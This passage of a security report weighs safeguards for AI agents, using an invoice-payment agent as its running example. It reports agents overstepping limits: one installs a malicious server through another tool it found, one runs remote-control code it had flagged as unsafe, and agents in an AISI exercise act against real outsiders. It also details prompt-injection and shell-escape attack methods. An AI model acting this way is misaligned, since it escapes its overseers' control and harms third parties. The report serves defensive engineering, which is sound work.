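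Official advice mostly agrees with the cautious position. In the conclusion to their joint guidance, the Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritizing resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The guidance also recommends containment measures that limit the "blast radius" (how far the damage from one failure can spread) and ways to return a system to an earlier, known-good state.

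OWASP's priorities have moved in a similar direction. *The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications raises "excessive agency", which means giving a system more power to act than it needs, from sixth place to third. The change reflects growing concern, but it is not evidence that any particular limit on that power works.

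A harder problem for the argument is that safeguards do not divide cleanly into those that reduce impact and those that reduce likelihood. For example, the payment function might refuse any account not in the firm's supplier register. This rule makes a bad payment less likely but does not limit the size of a loss, so on a strict reading it belongs with the filter. Yet an attacker cannot get past it by rewording an email, and the second and third premises support it almost as well as they support the cap.

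The earlier distinction between binding the runtime and influencing the model is more useful. David C likewise recommends concentrating on deterministic safeguards, meaning fixed rules outside the model. Limits on impact are usually deterministic, so ranking by impact works well in most cases, but a reliable rule that lowers likelihood deserves the same priority.

### Unknown probabilities

Nobody knows whether attackers will manipulate 1 in 10,000 of a firm's payments, and the firm's own records may be misleading. With the 90% filter and no cap, the firm can expect an average of 0.5 bad payments a year. If attacks arrive independently, it will see none in about 61% of years. After such a year, a manager could easily conclude that the filter had solved the problem, even though the next bad payment could still cost $100,000.

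The comparison between the two safeguards does not depend on the true rate. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the firm loses $5 million a year with no safeguards, $500,000 with the filter and $100,000 with the cap. If it is 1 in a million, the losses are $5,000, $500 and $100. In both cases, the loss with the cap is one-fifth of the loss with the filter, because changing the rate multiplies all three losses by the same factor.

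The rate does matter when deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost. At a rate of 1 in a million, operating the cap for $25,000 a year would cost a firm far more than it expected to save. The firm might still choose to do so if a single loss of $100,000 would put it out of business. Expected loss doesn't show whether a firm could survive such a loss, so a small company should also look at its worst single loss.

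### Harm without a natural cap

Software can cap the amount of a payment, but a data leak has no comparable number to cap. One email can contain every supplier's bank details, and nobody can recall the copies. OWASP describes an attack in which an email tells an agent that manages an inbox to find sensitive information, reply with it and then delete the original message. A limit of one email per task would not stop this attack, because it needs only one reply.

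The classes that Hsu and colleagues use show how easily this can be left out of a ranking. They mark the reversibility of reading data as "not applicable" and explain that this entry ignores leaks and theft through security weaknesses. To compensate, they record the data's sensitivity separately and note that it can make a read-only agent materially riskier.

Limits on impact can still work if the firm applies them to what the agent can read and where it can send that data. The software could give the invoice agent one supplier's bank details at a time and allow replies only to the address on that supplier's record. Liu and colleagues separately score the sensitivity of data, the harm from accumulating it and the number of paths by which it can leave. Separate scores are helpful because each risk needs a different limit.

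Even so, leaking a single record can cause most of the harm. If the agent must read a confidential contract to check an invoice, restricting it to one contract at a time does not reduce the harm from leaking that contract. The firm then has to give more priority to preventing the leak, or keep the contract away from the agent and have a person do the check.

### Risks from combined tools

A limit on each tool can miss what several tools do together. Suppose the invoice agent can edit suppliers' bank details in the register and pay any account listed there. An attacker can make the agent put their account in the register and then send that account an irreversible payment. On its own, the edit looks harmless because an internal record is easy to correct, and the payment looks safe because the agent can only pay accounts in the register.

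Splitting the tools between agents may not help. Hsu and colleagues point out that one agent may retrieve data, a second construct a transaction and a third submit it, so that together they perform an action that none of them could alone. They recommend recording the combined action and testing the whole system. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a customer-support system in which an attacker compromises a scheduling component, uses permissions that the system checked only at start-up and reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

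These cases weaken any ranking that scores tools separately, but the $2,000 cap still holds after an attacker has altered the register, because it applies at the last step, payment. Firms should therefore put their strictest limits on irreversible actions and assume that earlier steps may have gone wrong. They should also ask whether one agent needs to both edit the register and make payments. If only a person could edit the register, the attack above would fail.

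### The cost of lost usefulness

The surest way to limit an agent's impact is to give it no important tasks. David C discusses a simple proposal from social media to reduce a model's privileges to those of any party whose information it processes. The invoice agent would lose its power to pay as soon as it opened a supplier's email, because suppliers have no right to move the firm's money. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the proposal's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

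A cap carries the same cost on a smaller scale, since some genuine invoices also exceed $2,000. Staff can review those, which is similar to IMDA's description of agents that need approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. Suppose a tenth of the invoices are over the cap, each takes five minutes to review, and staff time costs $60 an hour. The firm would spend $25,000 a year on 5,000 reviews. The cap prevents $490,000 of losses, so its net benefit would be $465,000.

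If half the invoices were over the cap, the reviews would cost $125,000 and the net benefit would fall to $365,000. The 90% filter prevents $450,000 in losses, so it would be the better choice unless running it cost more than $85,000 a year or attackers learned to evade it. The calculation also assumes that staff reject every forged invoice they see, which is optimistic.

The firm could raise the cap to $10,000 so that fewer genuine payments are held for review. The expected loss would then be $50,000, the same as with the 90% filter. The right cap depends on the firm's ordinary invoices, so a standard can sensibly require a cap but should let the firm set the amount.

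### Scoring severity with AIVSS

Many firms have no loss figures to put into a formula, and security teams often use severity scores instead. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores a weakness in an agent from 0 to 10. Version 0.8, whose release Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates to 19 March, still appeared to be the latest in early December 2026. It has four inputs:

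- The base score comes from version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used measure of how severe a software flaw is, and also runs from 0 to 10.
- Ten factors describe the agent: its autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changes of identity, links with other agents and ability to modify itself. An assessor gives each one 0, 0.5 or 1.
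- The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack or described one in detail, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
- The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that someone has tested.

The calculation starts from the base score and uses the agent's properties to close part of the gap between that score and 10:

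uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker injects instructions through an agent's public interface, and the agent uses internal code-generation tools to infect the company's systems. The base score is 9.4. The agent gets 0.5 each for memory and self-modification and 1 for each of the other eight factors, for a total of 9. OWASP uses a threat multiplier of 0.97 and assumes no effective mitigation.

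The uplift is (10 − 9.4) × 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.5238. Adding the base score of 9.4 gives 9.9238, and the mitigation factor of 1 leaves it unchanged. The reported score is 9.9, in the "critical" band, which starts at 9.0.

A score such as 9.9 is far more precise than the judgements behind it. OWASP accepts much of this, warning that the gap between 5 and 6 does not represent the same difference in harm as the gap between 9 and 10, and telling users not to average scores or rank findings by decimals within a band. But the formula adds up ten coarse ratings as if each step on every scale meant the same amount, so reading the scores carefully does not fix the problem.

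OWASP tells users to act on score differences that cross a severity band boundary, but a half-point change in one factor can still be enough to cross one. In another OWASP example, an employee corrupts the database that a public relations agent draws its information from. The base score is 5.8, the factors total 7.5 and the final score is 8.9, which is rated "high". If a second assessor gave the agent's tools a 1 instead of 0.5, the final score would be 9.1 and the finding would be rated "critical".

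The score is also a poor guide to which safeguard to choose. If a person had to approve everything the agent did in the tool misuse example, its autonomy rating would fall from 1 to 0, but the score would still round to 9.9. The approval step would noticeably lower the score only if the assessor also counted it as mitigation. Strong mitigation would reduce the score to 6.6, in the "medium" band, but the same 0.67 multiplier applies to every strong safeguard. In the invoice example, the cap removes 98% of the expected loss and the filter removes 90%, but AIVSS cannot record the difference. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and intends to adjust it as organisations report results.

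AIVSS is better at showing where the risk comes from. OWASP describes a flaw with a base score of only 2.1 that rises to 7.1 because of the agent around it. In such cases, it advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, since patching the flaw would barely reduce the risk. The project is also developing a companion method that uses decision trees, which may be better suited to choosing safeguards than a numerical score.

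### Tying every control to a named risk

Unlike AIVSS, GovTech's risk register leads directly to controls. An entry for the invoice agent might be "paying an attacker's account because of instructions hidden in an invoice". In this entry, the ability is carrying out business transactions, the failure is manipulation by an outsider, and the harm is fraud.

The development team rates the impact and likelihood of each risk that applies to its agent and sets a threshold for each rating. It must then adopt or adapt the controls for every risk that passes. Khoo and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical research assistant that searches the web and writes reports. Of the 38 risks that apply to it, 10 pass thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and those 10 have 17 controls. A second hypothetical agent, which builds web applications for people who cannot program, has 48 applicable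 risks. (The paper's draft register is longer than the 46-risk version described earlier.) The agent's owner sets both thresholds at 3, and 25 risks pass.

Listing controls against the risks they address makes gaps and duplication easier to see. If the invoice firm listed its filter and its cap against the risk of fraudulent payments, it would notice that the cap does nothing about leaked bank details. It could also drop any control that addressed no listed risk. Unlike AIVSS, which scores the severity of a weakness, the register leads to a specific list of things to build.

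Khoo and colleagues accept controls that reduce either impact or likelihood, so the register does not by itself put controls that limit impact first. For prompt injection through malicious websites, which they rate 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood in the research assistant, the three controls are an attack detector, a web content filter and a structured search tool. All three make an injection less likely to succeed, but none limits what the agent can do afterwards.

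The threshold can also remove a serious risk from consideration. A team rating the risk per payment might call a 1 in 10,000 chance of manipulation rare, which would put it below the research assistant's threshold of 4. Over a year, the same rate produces five bad payments and a loss of $500,000, so a team rating the risk per year would call it very likely. Teams should rate likelihood over a fixed period and account for the number of actions in that period. For irreversible actions such as payments, they would do better to apply the threshold to impact alone, because they have the least reason to trust their likelihood ratings.

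## Judging whether a safeguard is mature enough to require

Ranking by risk shows which safeguard would help most if it worked. Before a firm requires a safeguard, it also needs evidence that the safeguard works and a way to check that each team has installed it properly.

### Mature controls and mature organisations

In security, "maturity" more often describes organisations than controls. OWASP published a maturity framework for agent security in June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), the framework is meant to help organisations close the gap between the agents they deploy and the governance those agents need. It can help a firm judge whether it is ready to run an agent, but not whether a particular filter or sandbox works.

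The maturity of a control is separate from the maturity of the organisation that uses it. A small company with no security staff can buy a widely used sandbox. That sandbox is a more mature control than an injection filter that nobody has tested against a determined attacker, even if the filter is installed by a bank with an excellent security department.

Some schemes mix the maturity of an organisation with the maturity of its controls. *Agentic AI Security Capability Maturity Model* (2026), a proposal on a practitioner's personal wiki, ranks organisations on five levels. The first three describe controls already in use at well-run organisations. The fifth includes capabilities that vendors offered as products or specifications in May 2026, though few organisations had combined them all. An organisation therefore reaches the top level partly by adopting new controls, which probably have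 the shortest record of use.

### Five tests for a control

A control is mature enough to require if it passes five tests:

1. The requirement is precise enough that two engineers would build roughly the same thing from it.
2. Someone can check whether an installation passes or fails.
3. Firms can buy, download or easily build a working version.
4. Its cost is known, including delays and false alarms.
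5. It still works when attackers know about it and adapt.

The $2,000 payment cap does well on the first four criteria. It takes one sentence to specify, a tester can check it by submitting a payment of $2,001, and the firm can write it into its own payment function. The main drawback is the time staff spend on larger invoices. The cap passes the fifth criterion only alongside a limit on total payments, because attackers can split a large theft into smaller payments.

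Two of the published schemes have similar rules for writing requirements. GovTech wants each control to state who must do what, to what, and by when, and to be easy to validate. OWASP says that every AISVS requirement should be "verifiable, testable, and implementable". A control can meet both sets of rules and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

The control catalogue from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires software to block or sanitise any input in which validation detects prompt injection. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a filter that never detected anything would comply.

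Sandboxes do well on availability and cost. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) sorts the products it compares into four classes, from containers to full virtual machines. Researchers had already surveyed these classes in 2021. gVisor (2026) reports that engineers at the technology company Tencent ran code-testing workloads for agents in the gVisor sandbox. They found compatibility problems in about 1.7% of test cases and fixed them, which gives firms a figure they can use in planning.

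The burden of an injection filter is harder to predict, because it depends mostly on how often the filter blocks genuine work. In tests with web-browsing agents, *WARD* (2026) found false alarm rates of 7% and 13% for two earlier guard models and about 0.25% for its own. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) warns that a filter's false alarm rate on ordinary prose does not predict its rate on the output of an agent's tools. A firm therefore has to measure that rate on its own agent's data.

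The same study found that four detectors caught more than half of the injections in each of two agent benchmarks with false alarms near zero, and two of the four caught more than 70%. The results are useful, but they provide little evidence about the fifth test because every attack came from a fixed template.

Runtime checks have not clearly passed the fifth test either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and optimises against it. Testers measure how many attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still does and how often it asks for approval. According to the paper, it was unknown in June 2026 whether fixed checks on actions would survive a strong attack of this kind. This uncertainty matters less for a cap on payments, which is simple enough to reason about directly,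 than for a complicated set of rules about which commands are safe.

OWASP's Research Wiki is the closest thing to a published list of maturity ratings. For each AISVS requirement, it gives audit steps, ratings of the available tools and open research questions. A firm should check these tool ratings as well as a requirement's level before making the requirement mandatory. *Security Controls for AI Stacks*, from the same personal wiki as the five-level model, rates kill switches, tool-call interception and the rollback of an agent's state all as "Developing", but these ratings are one practitioner's, and a single label doesn't help much in ranking three such different controls.

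### Gore's study of ready-made controls

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) tests whether ready-made controls work on coding agents and whether an organisation can distribute them to all its developers through the harness. The study assumes a developer with no security expertise who lets the agent act without asking permission.

Its 23 tests cover five of the ten risks in OWASP's list for agents: hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges, compromised supply chains and unexpected code execution. In one test, a PDF contains an instruction to add a marker word to the agent's answer. In others, the agent is asked to delete a file, write to a forbidden folder or install a malicious skill (a package of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular task).

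A pass scores 1, a mixed result 0.5 and a failure 0. A mixed result often meant that a malicious instruction reached the model but the agent did not follow it.

Gore first ran the tests on two commercial agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, both set to allow all actions. The second phase added four controls: a commercial content filter, a sandbox called nono, a skill scanner and a ban on deleting files from the command line. In the third phase, Gore tested Pi, a minimal open-source harness, without added controls. The fourth phase used SHarD, Gore's version of Pi, which includes the sandbox, skill scanner and deletion ban. A developer can install SHarD with one command.

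The scores before and after Gore added the controls were:

| Category | Tests | Claude Code | Codex | Pi, then SHarD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 9 | 66.7%, 66.7% | 61.1%, 61.1% | 37.5%, 44.4% (no filter in either) |
| Skill scanning | 6 | 58.3%, 100% | 16.7%, 75.0% | 58.3%, 100% |
| Tool restriction | 2 | 50.0%, 100% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 50.0%, 100% |
| Sandbox | 6 | 58.3%, 100% | 50.0%, 83.3% | 66.7%, 100% |
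| All tests | 23 | 60.9%, 87.0% | 45.7%, 69.6% | 52.3%, 78.3% |

Gore dropped the content filter because it improved neither agent's score and interfered with other controls. It responded in only one of the nine tests that targeted it. During a skill scan, it flagged the scanner as an attempted injection and broke the workflow, so Gore had to turn the filter off except during the filter's own tests. The models had already resisted many of the injections without the filter, so it had less room to help.

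These scores are weaker evidence against injection filters than they appear, because only five of the nine tests contained injected instructions. Three were requests for the agent to reveal passwords or keys from a file, and one was a request to install a malicious tool server. The scores also come from one unnamed product, although Gore looked at several.

The other three controls worked well enough to keep, and SHarD passed all 14 of their tests. Gore notes that all three have rules written as code and enforced at or near the point where the agent acts, and proposes these two traits as signs that a control is suitable for distribution. This is a hypothesis, since the study covered only four controls.

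Some of the gains are also smaller than they look. One of the two tool restriction tests checks that the agent can still write a file, so the rise from 50% to 100% comes from a single blocked deletion. In several skill tests, an agent without a scanner could earn at most half a point for recognising a malicious skill, because it had to read the skill to do so.

Of the three controls Gore kept, the skill scanner has the weakest case for being mandatory. It is a detector that relies partly on a language model. The rule to scan before installing is written into the agent's instructions, so it influences the model, but the runtime doesn't enforce it. SHarD passed both tests of whether the agent could be talked out of scanning, but a more persistent attacker might succeed. The scanner is also slow. The skill tests took between 1 minute 49 seconds and 8 minutes 13 seconds with it, and 18 to 30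 seconds without.

Even the sandbox did not fit every product. Gore could not get its network filter to work with a component of Codex. If a standard had required this particular sandbox, Codex users could not have complied fully. Requiring network restrictions instead would have let them look for another way to comply.

Gore designed the tests as functional probes, which show whether a control works at all. A control that fails such a probe is a poor candidate for a mandatory tier, but one that passes may still fail against a skilled attacker. For example, Gore acknowledges that an agent could get around the tool restriction by deleting the file without using the blocked command.

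The study also relied on one researcher, one computer and models whose behavior varies between runs. In one run, SHarD happened to review its skills, found the scanner's instructions and identified the request as a likely injection before opening the PDF. It never did this again in similar tests. In another run, Pi could not install the malicious tool server itself, so it searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. Gore had not anticipated this when planning the tests, and a sandbox could have prevented it by keeping the agent out of Claude Code's folders.

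### Penetration tests of two proprietary systems

Gore's probes show that some controls work under easy conditions. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when professional testers from IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025.

The first was an assistant that diagnoses bug reports on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and drafts fixes. The testers had its source code and a copy running separately from customers. They assumed an attacker who could post a bug report but not change any code. The assistant started work only when the project's owner tagged the report.

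The testers hid instructions in a link with no visible text, so the owner would see blank space but the assistant would read the raw text. The assistant could run only approved commands, but two of these, *sed* and *find*, can launch other programs, so the testers could run anything they liked. They took remote control of the assistant's container (a lightweight isolated environment) and found that it could reach cloud storage holding copies of other projects.

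The second system was a platform on which customers build their own agents. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging screen also let users run code without going through the model. The container allowed connections to any outside address and kept data from earlier sessions, so one customer might have seen another's files.

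The GitHub assistant's developers had relied on three safeguards. They regarded an owner who tagged a report as "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". They checked commands against lists of approved and banned text. They also relied on their existing cloud monitoring, which did not flag the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend four "foundational" controls for every agent: sandboxing, fine-grained access control, input and output sanitisation, and logging and monitoring. Their tests support the first two most directly, because weak isolation and excessive access turned a manipulated agent into a compromised system. Better logging is also a reasonable recommendation, since the products did not always record what the agent was doing internally. The tests support sanitisation less directly, because hidden text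 got through but the team does not report testing whether a sanitiser would have stopped it. The team tested only two systems, which is too few to show how common any of these weaknesses are.

The team also reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had sandboxes and detailed access rules, but its main session ran outside the sandbox by default, and the rules applied at so many levels that users could easily misconfigure them. Even mature software can be an immature control in the form most people use.

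### Requiring a filter that nobody can rely on

Gore left out injection filters, but GovTech makes them a cardinal control for agents that search the web. It gives a lower rank to preferring search results from verified websites. FINOS requires input validation for all four of its data sensitivity labels, and Eykholt and colleagues include detecting injection patterns in their foundational controls.

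These positions are closer than they look, because nobody here claims that filters are reliable. GovTech itself warns that filters may not generalise to new attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* summarises David C as arguing that attempts to detect injections are "doomed to failure", but in the passage it quotes, he rules out only a complete fix, so a filter that stops some attacks could still be worth having.

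The best argument for requiring a filter is that it is cheap and stops unskilled attackers, who may reuse published techniques. For the invoice firm, a filter that caught 70% of attempts would prevent $7,000 of the $10,000 in yearly losses that still occur with the payment cap in place.

The filter is cheap only if it raises few false alarms. Suppose it screens one email for each of the 50,000 invoices, and each false alarm takes five minutes of staff time at $60 an hour. At the rates that *WARD* reports for the two earlier guard models, false alarms would cost the firm about $18,000 or $33,000 a year, far more than the filter saves. At WARD's own rate, they would cost about $625. These rates come from agents browsing the web, and an invoice agent's could be quite different, but they show that a standard cannot assume a filter will pay for itself.

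A firm can sensibly require an unreliable control if it has measured the control's downsides on its own data, the control doesn't interfere with stronger ones (as the filter in Gore's study did), and nobody loosens another limit because the control is there. The last condition is the hardest to enforce, because a manager who has paid for a filter will be tempted to raise the payment cap.

Splitting the requirement would settle part of the dispute. "Sanitisation" covers both removing text that human readers cannot see, such as the empty link in the bug report, and recognising malicious meaning in text that anyone can read. Removing hidden text is much easier to specify and check. A tester could send the invoice agent a PDF containing hidden text and see whether that text reached the model. A firm could require this now, although attackers could still write their instructions in visible text.

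The control for recognising malicious meaning fits GovTech's level 1 better than level 0. At level 1, a team using Gore's filter could switch it off where it broke the skill scanner, rather than having to find a different filter or break the rule, as it would at level 0.

### The case for and against early requirements

Requiring an immature control can produce paperwork and false confidence. If auditors cannot test whether a control works, they can only check that it exists. The firm then spends time collecting purchase records and policy documents, and managers who see a completed checklist may give the agent more power than they otherwise would.

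The GitHub assistant shows how such confidence can arise. Its developers could have listed user approval, command restrictions and monitoring as being in place, but all three failed. The paper does not say that any outside rule had required these safeguards, so the case shows that weak controls can mislead a team, but not that mandates make this more likely.

Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to move beyond mandates for "secure development" and supply tools that developers can add without being security experts, such as a hardened sandbox they can set up with a simple call. GovTech tries to do some of both by telling people who write a control, in its guidelines, to build or recommend a tool for it.

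Defenders of early requirements reply that vendors have little reason to improve a product, or pay for independent tests of it, until customers have to buy one, so a control that isn't required may never mature. There are some signs that a market is forming. SecureIQLab (2026), a security testing company, published a test plan for products that inspect an agent's inputs and actions as it runs, and *WARD* reports far fewer false alarms than earlier guard models.

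Neither development shows that requirements were the cause. Sandboxes also suggest that a control can mature without a mandate. Tencent's engineers adopted gVisor because they needed to run huge numbers of agent workloads, which required fixing the compatibility problems.

The market argument also depends on buyers being able to tell a good product from a bad one. If they can't, requiring every firm to have a filter mostly rewards whoever sells the cheapest. An early requirement would do more good if it covered measurement. Firms that use a filter could be required to record how many attacks it catches, including attacks that testers revise after each failure, and how much genuine work it blocks. Vendors would then have figures to compete on. A firm could still keep a poor filter, but it would have less excuse for using that filter to justify a higher payment cap.

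## Scoped tool access

Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs, has a much longer record than any injection filter. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, credits its formal statement to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Scoped tool access applies the rule to agents, and the hard part is working out what a task needs. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start.

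### Five dimensions of scope

A complete scope specifies five things:

- Tools: which functions the agent can call.
- Parameter values: what it can put into those calls, such as the payee and amount of a payment.
- Data: which records the tools can read, and how much of each record they return to the model.
- Time: how long the permission lasts.
- Principal: the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

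The procurement agent in the guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners had weak limits on all five. The organisation had reviewed the agent's broad permissions only at deployment, and an attacker who compromised a minor tool gained all of them. A cap on payments would have limited the damage, and permissions that expired after each job would have given the attacker less access. Checking who made each request could have stopped actions that an ordinary user wasn't authorised to take.

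### What an agent can do, may do and should do

An agent's tools, credentials and network connections determine what it can do. The organisation's rules allow only some of those actions, and the user usually wants even fewer of them for a given task. Scoping limits the agent to actions the rules allow, but it can still take an allowed action that nobody wanted.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent much like the one in this report. The agent notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to enter into one. The invoice firm could block this by requiring every payment to match an open purchase order. Software can check that rule, but the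 rule covers only the part of the user's intention that somebody thought of in advance.

Tool access can also permit actions that no one has authorised. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber security challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. No agent broke out of its sandbox. The institute had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against outsiders. It found no real-world harm from the actions.

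The rate is weak evidence about ordinary office agents. The institute had switched off the models' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. The access was a problem whatever the rate, because a connection opened for downloads was also open for everything else. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented this failure, but a shorter list of reachable addresses might have. AISI is now adding finer network controls to these tests and will require staff to justify internet access each time.

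### Tool lists and parameter limits

The simplest form of scoping is an allowlist, which names the functions the runtime will run and blocks all others. The Five Eyes agencies want the list to name approved versions of each tool too. This is useful because, as OpenAI explains, an update may give a read-only connector the ability to change data. The new function should stay blocked until someone has reviewed it.

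Developers still need the list because many models don't reliably choose the least privileged tool that works. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios, each offering three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools that could all complete the task. Six of the models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but at 50,000 invoices a year, even a 3% rate would mean unnecessary access on 1,500 invoices.

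The best measurement of what a list can achieve comes from *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026). The study ran GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks such as paying a bill and plants an attacker's instructions in the data it reads. The agent ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's resources) with mathematical proofs of its security. Attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when every function was available, and in 7% when the kernel blocked all functions that the user's task did not need. The attacks still misled the model, which attempted 2,095 forbidden calls, but the kernel blocked them all.

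The limits may have prevented the agent from completing some tasks. When there was no attack, it completed 58% of tasks with the limits and 68% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of only 37 tasks could easily miss a real drop of that size. The security result is a best case, as Alhindi acknowledges, because the lists came from the benchmark's own solutions to each task. A developer who did not know the task in advance would have to allow more.

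Every attack that still succeeded used only functions the task needed. About half used the payment function to send money to the attacker. A list of allowed tools cannot prevent this, so the scope also has to cover parameters. The AISVS draft chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires limits on both tools and parameters at level 1.

Parameters are safest when the agent does not supply them. For example, if the firm's payment function takes an invoice number and looks up the supplier's account in the register, an email cannot redirect the payment even if it fools the model. The firm then only has to limit the payment amount and protect the register.

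### Credentials

An agent's credentials, the keys or tokens it uses to access other services, can let it do much more than its task requires. Alhindi recounts an attack on an agent that was reading problem reports in a public GitHub project. One report contained instructions to copy data from private projects into public view, and the agent could do so because its token worked for all of them.

OpenAI recommends a separate token for each task, tied to the user who started the task and the runtime that carries it out. The runtime exchanges this token for short-lived credentials that each cover a specific resource and action. If an invoice agent's credentials lasted ten minutes, an attacker who found one in the logs a day later could not use it.

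At level 2, the AISVS draft also requires firms to keep credentials out of the model's context. Anything in the context can end up in the model's output, so an injected instruction could make the agent email a key to an attacker. A separate program called a credential broker can add the key to a request after the model has written it. A manipulated agent can still request a payment through the broker, so limits on the payee and amount remain necessary.

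### Sandboxes and limits on network traffic

An operating-system sandbox restricts which files a program can open, which system functions it can use and which network addresses it can reach. The AISVS draft makes a sandbox a level 1 requirement for every tool. The sandbox also restricts code that bypasses the tool list, which applies only to calls that go through the runtime. For example, if a malicious PDF exploits a bug in the program that opens attachments, the attacker's code runs without making any tool call, and only the sandbox limits what it can reach. OpenAI points out that a harness may not include a sandbox, so a firm should check whether its agent product has one.

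Limits on outgoing traffic are especially useful against data theft. The invoice agent needs to reach the mail server, the order database, the bank and the company that hosts the model. The program that opens attachments needs no network connection. Data can still leak through permitted connections, for example in an email to one supplier that contains another supplier's prices.

These controls are also software and can have flaws. According to Alhindi, the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 did so through a flaw in the only way out, a proxy for downloading software packages.

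### Requiring two permissions

Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because it used its own authority on behalf of a user who had no authority to write to that file. The usual safeguard is to allow an action only if both the agent and the user have permission to perform it. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a working implementation in which the agent's effective permissions are the intersection of the two sets, so an agent can reduce a user's access but never expand it.

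Under this rule, an agent can do only what both it and the person instructing it are authorised to do. If the invoice agent can pay up to $2,000 and a junior clerk can authorise up to $500, the agent can pay up to $500 for that clerk. A finance director who can authorise $100,000 is still limited to $2,000 through the agent. The rule would also stop an attack in the Five Eyes guidance, in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete the logs, but it could not do so for an insider who lacks that permission.

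Software can apply the rule only if it can tell the agent and the user apart. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* therefore recommends giving agents their own identities and preventing them from assuming roles meant for people. The agent must also be unable to misstate who is calling. In Alhindi's system, the kernel attaches a fixed number to each call, and the tool identifies the agent by that number, whatever name the agent gives.

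The two-permission rule protects much less against prompt injection. When a supplier's email manipulates the invoice agent during a clerk's task, both the agent and the clerk have permission to pay. The supplier does not, but the software never checks the supplier's permissions because the supplier is not the user. The rule also requires a user to check, so if the agent runs overnight with nobody at work, the firm has to decide in advance whose authority the agent is using.

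### The invoice agent's scope in full

The invoice agent and the sub-agent that reads attachments need separate scopes. With invented figures, they could look like this:

| Dimension | Invoice agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read an email, look up an order, look up a supplier, schedule a payment, reply to a supplier, refer an invoice to staff | None |
| Parameter values | Payments only against an open order, up to $2,000 each and $6,000 per supplier per week; account taken from the register; replies only to the address in the register | Returns only the supplier's name, invoice number, order number and amount |
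| Data | The invoice mailbox, plus the order and supplier record for the current invoice, without bank details | One attachment |
| Time | Credentials expire after one invoice or ten minutes; the whole scope lapses after 90 days unless its owner renews it | Ends when it returns the four fields |
| Principal | The accounts manager, whose own authority must cover each payment | The same manager, for that invoice only |

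The agent has no shell, no web browser and no way to edit the supplier register or delete email. It does not receive bank details because the payment function looks them up. In the original design, the sub-agent returned those details, which would have let an attacker's account number through as a valid field. A supplier who has changed banks would have to contact a member of staff.

If a thief split a $100,000 theft into 50 invoices, the weekly limit would hold the loss to $6,000 in the first week. The limit only helps if someone reviews the payments, because at $6,000 a week the thief could still take $312,000 in a year.

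### A tool that can do almost anything

A shell is a program that runs typed commands, including commands that start other programs. An agent that can run any shell command can therefore do almost anything the computer can do, even if the shell is the only tool on its allowlist. Limiting the agent to a list of approved commands is only a little better, because some of those commands may be able to launch other programs. IBM's testers used two such commands to take over the GitHub assistant.

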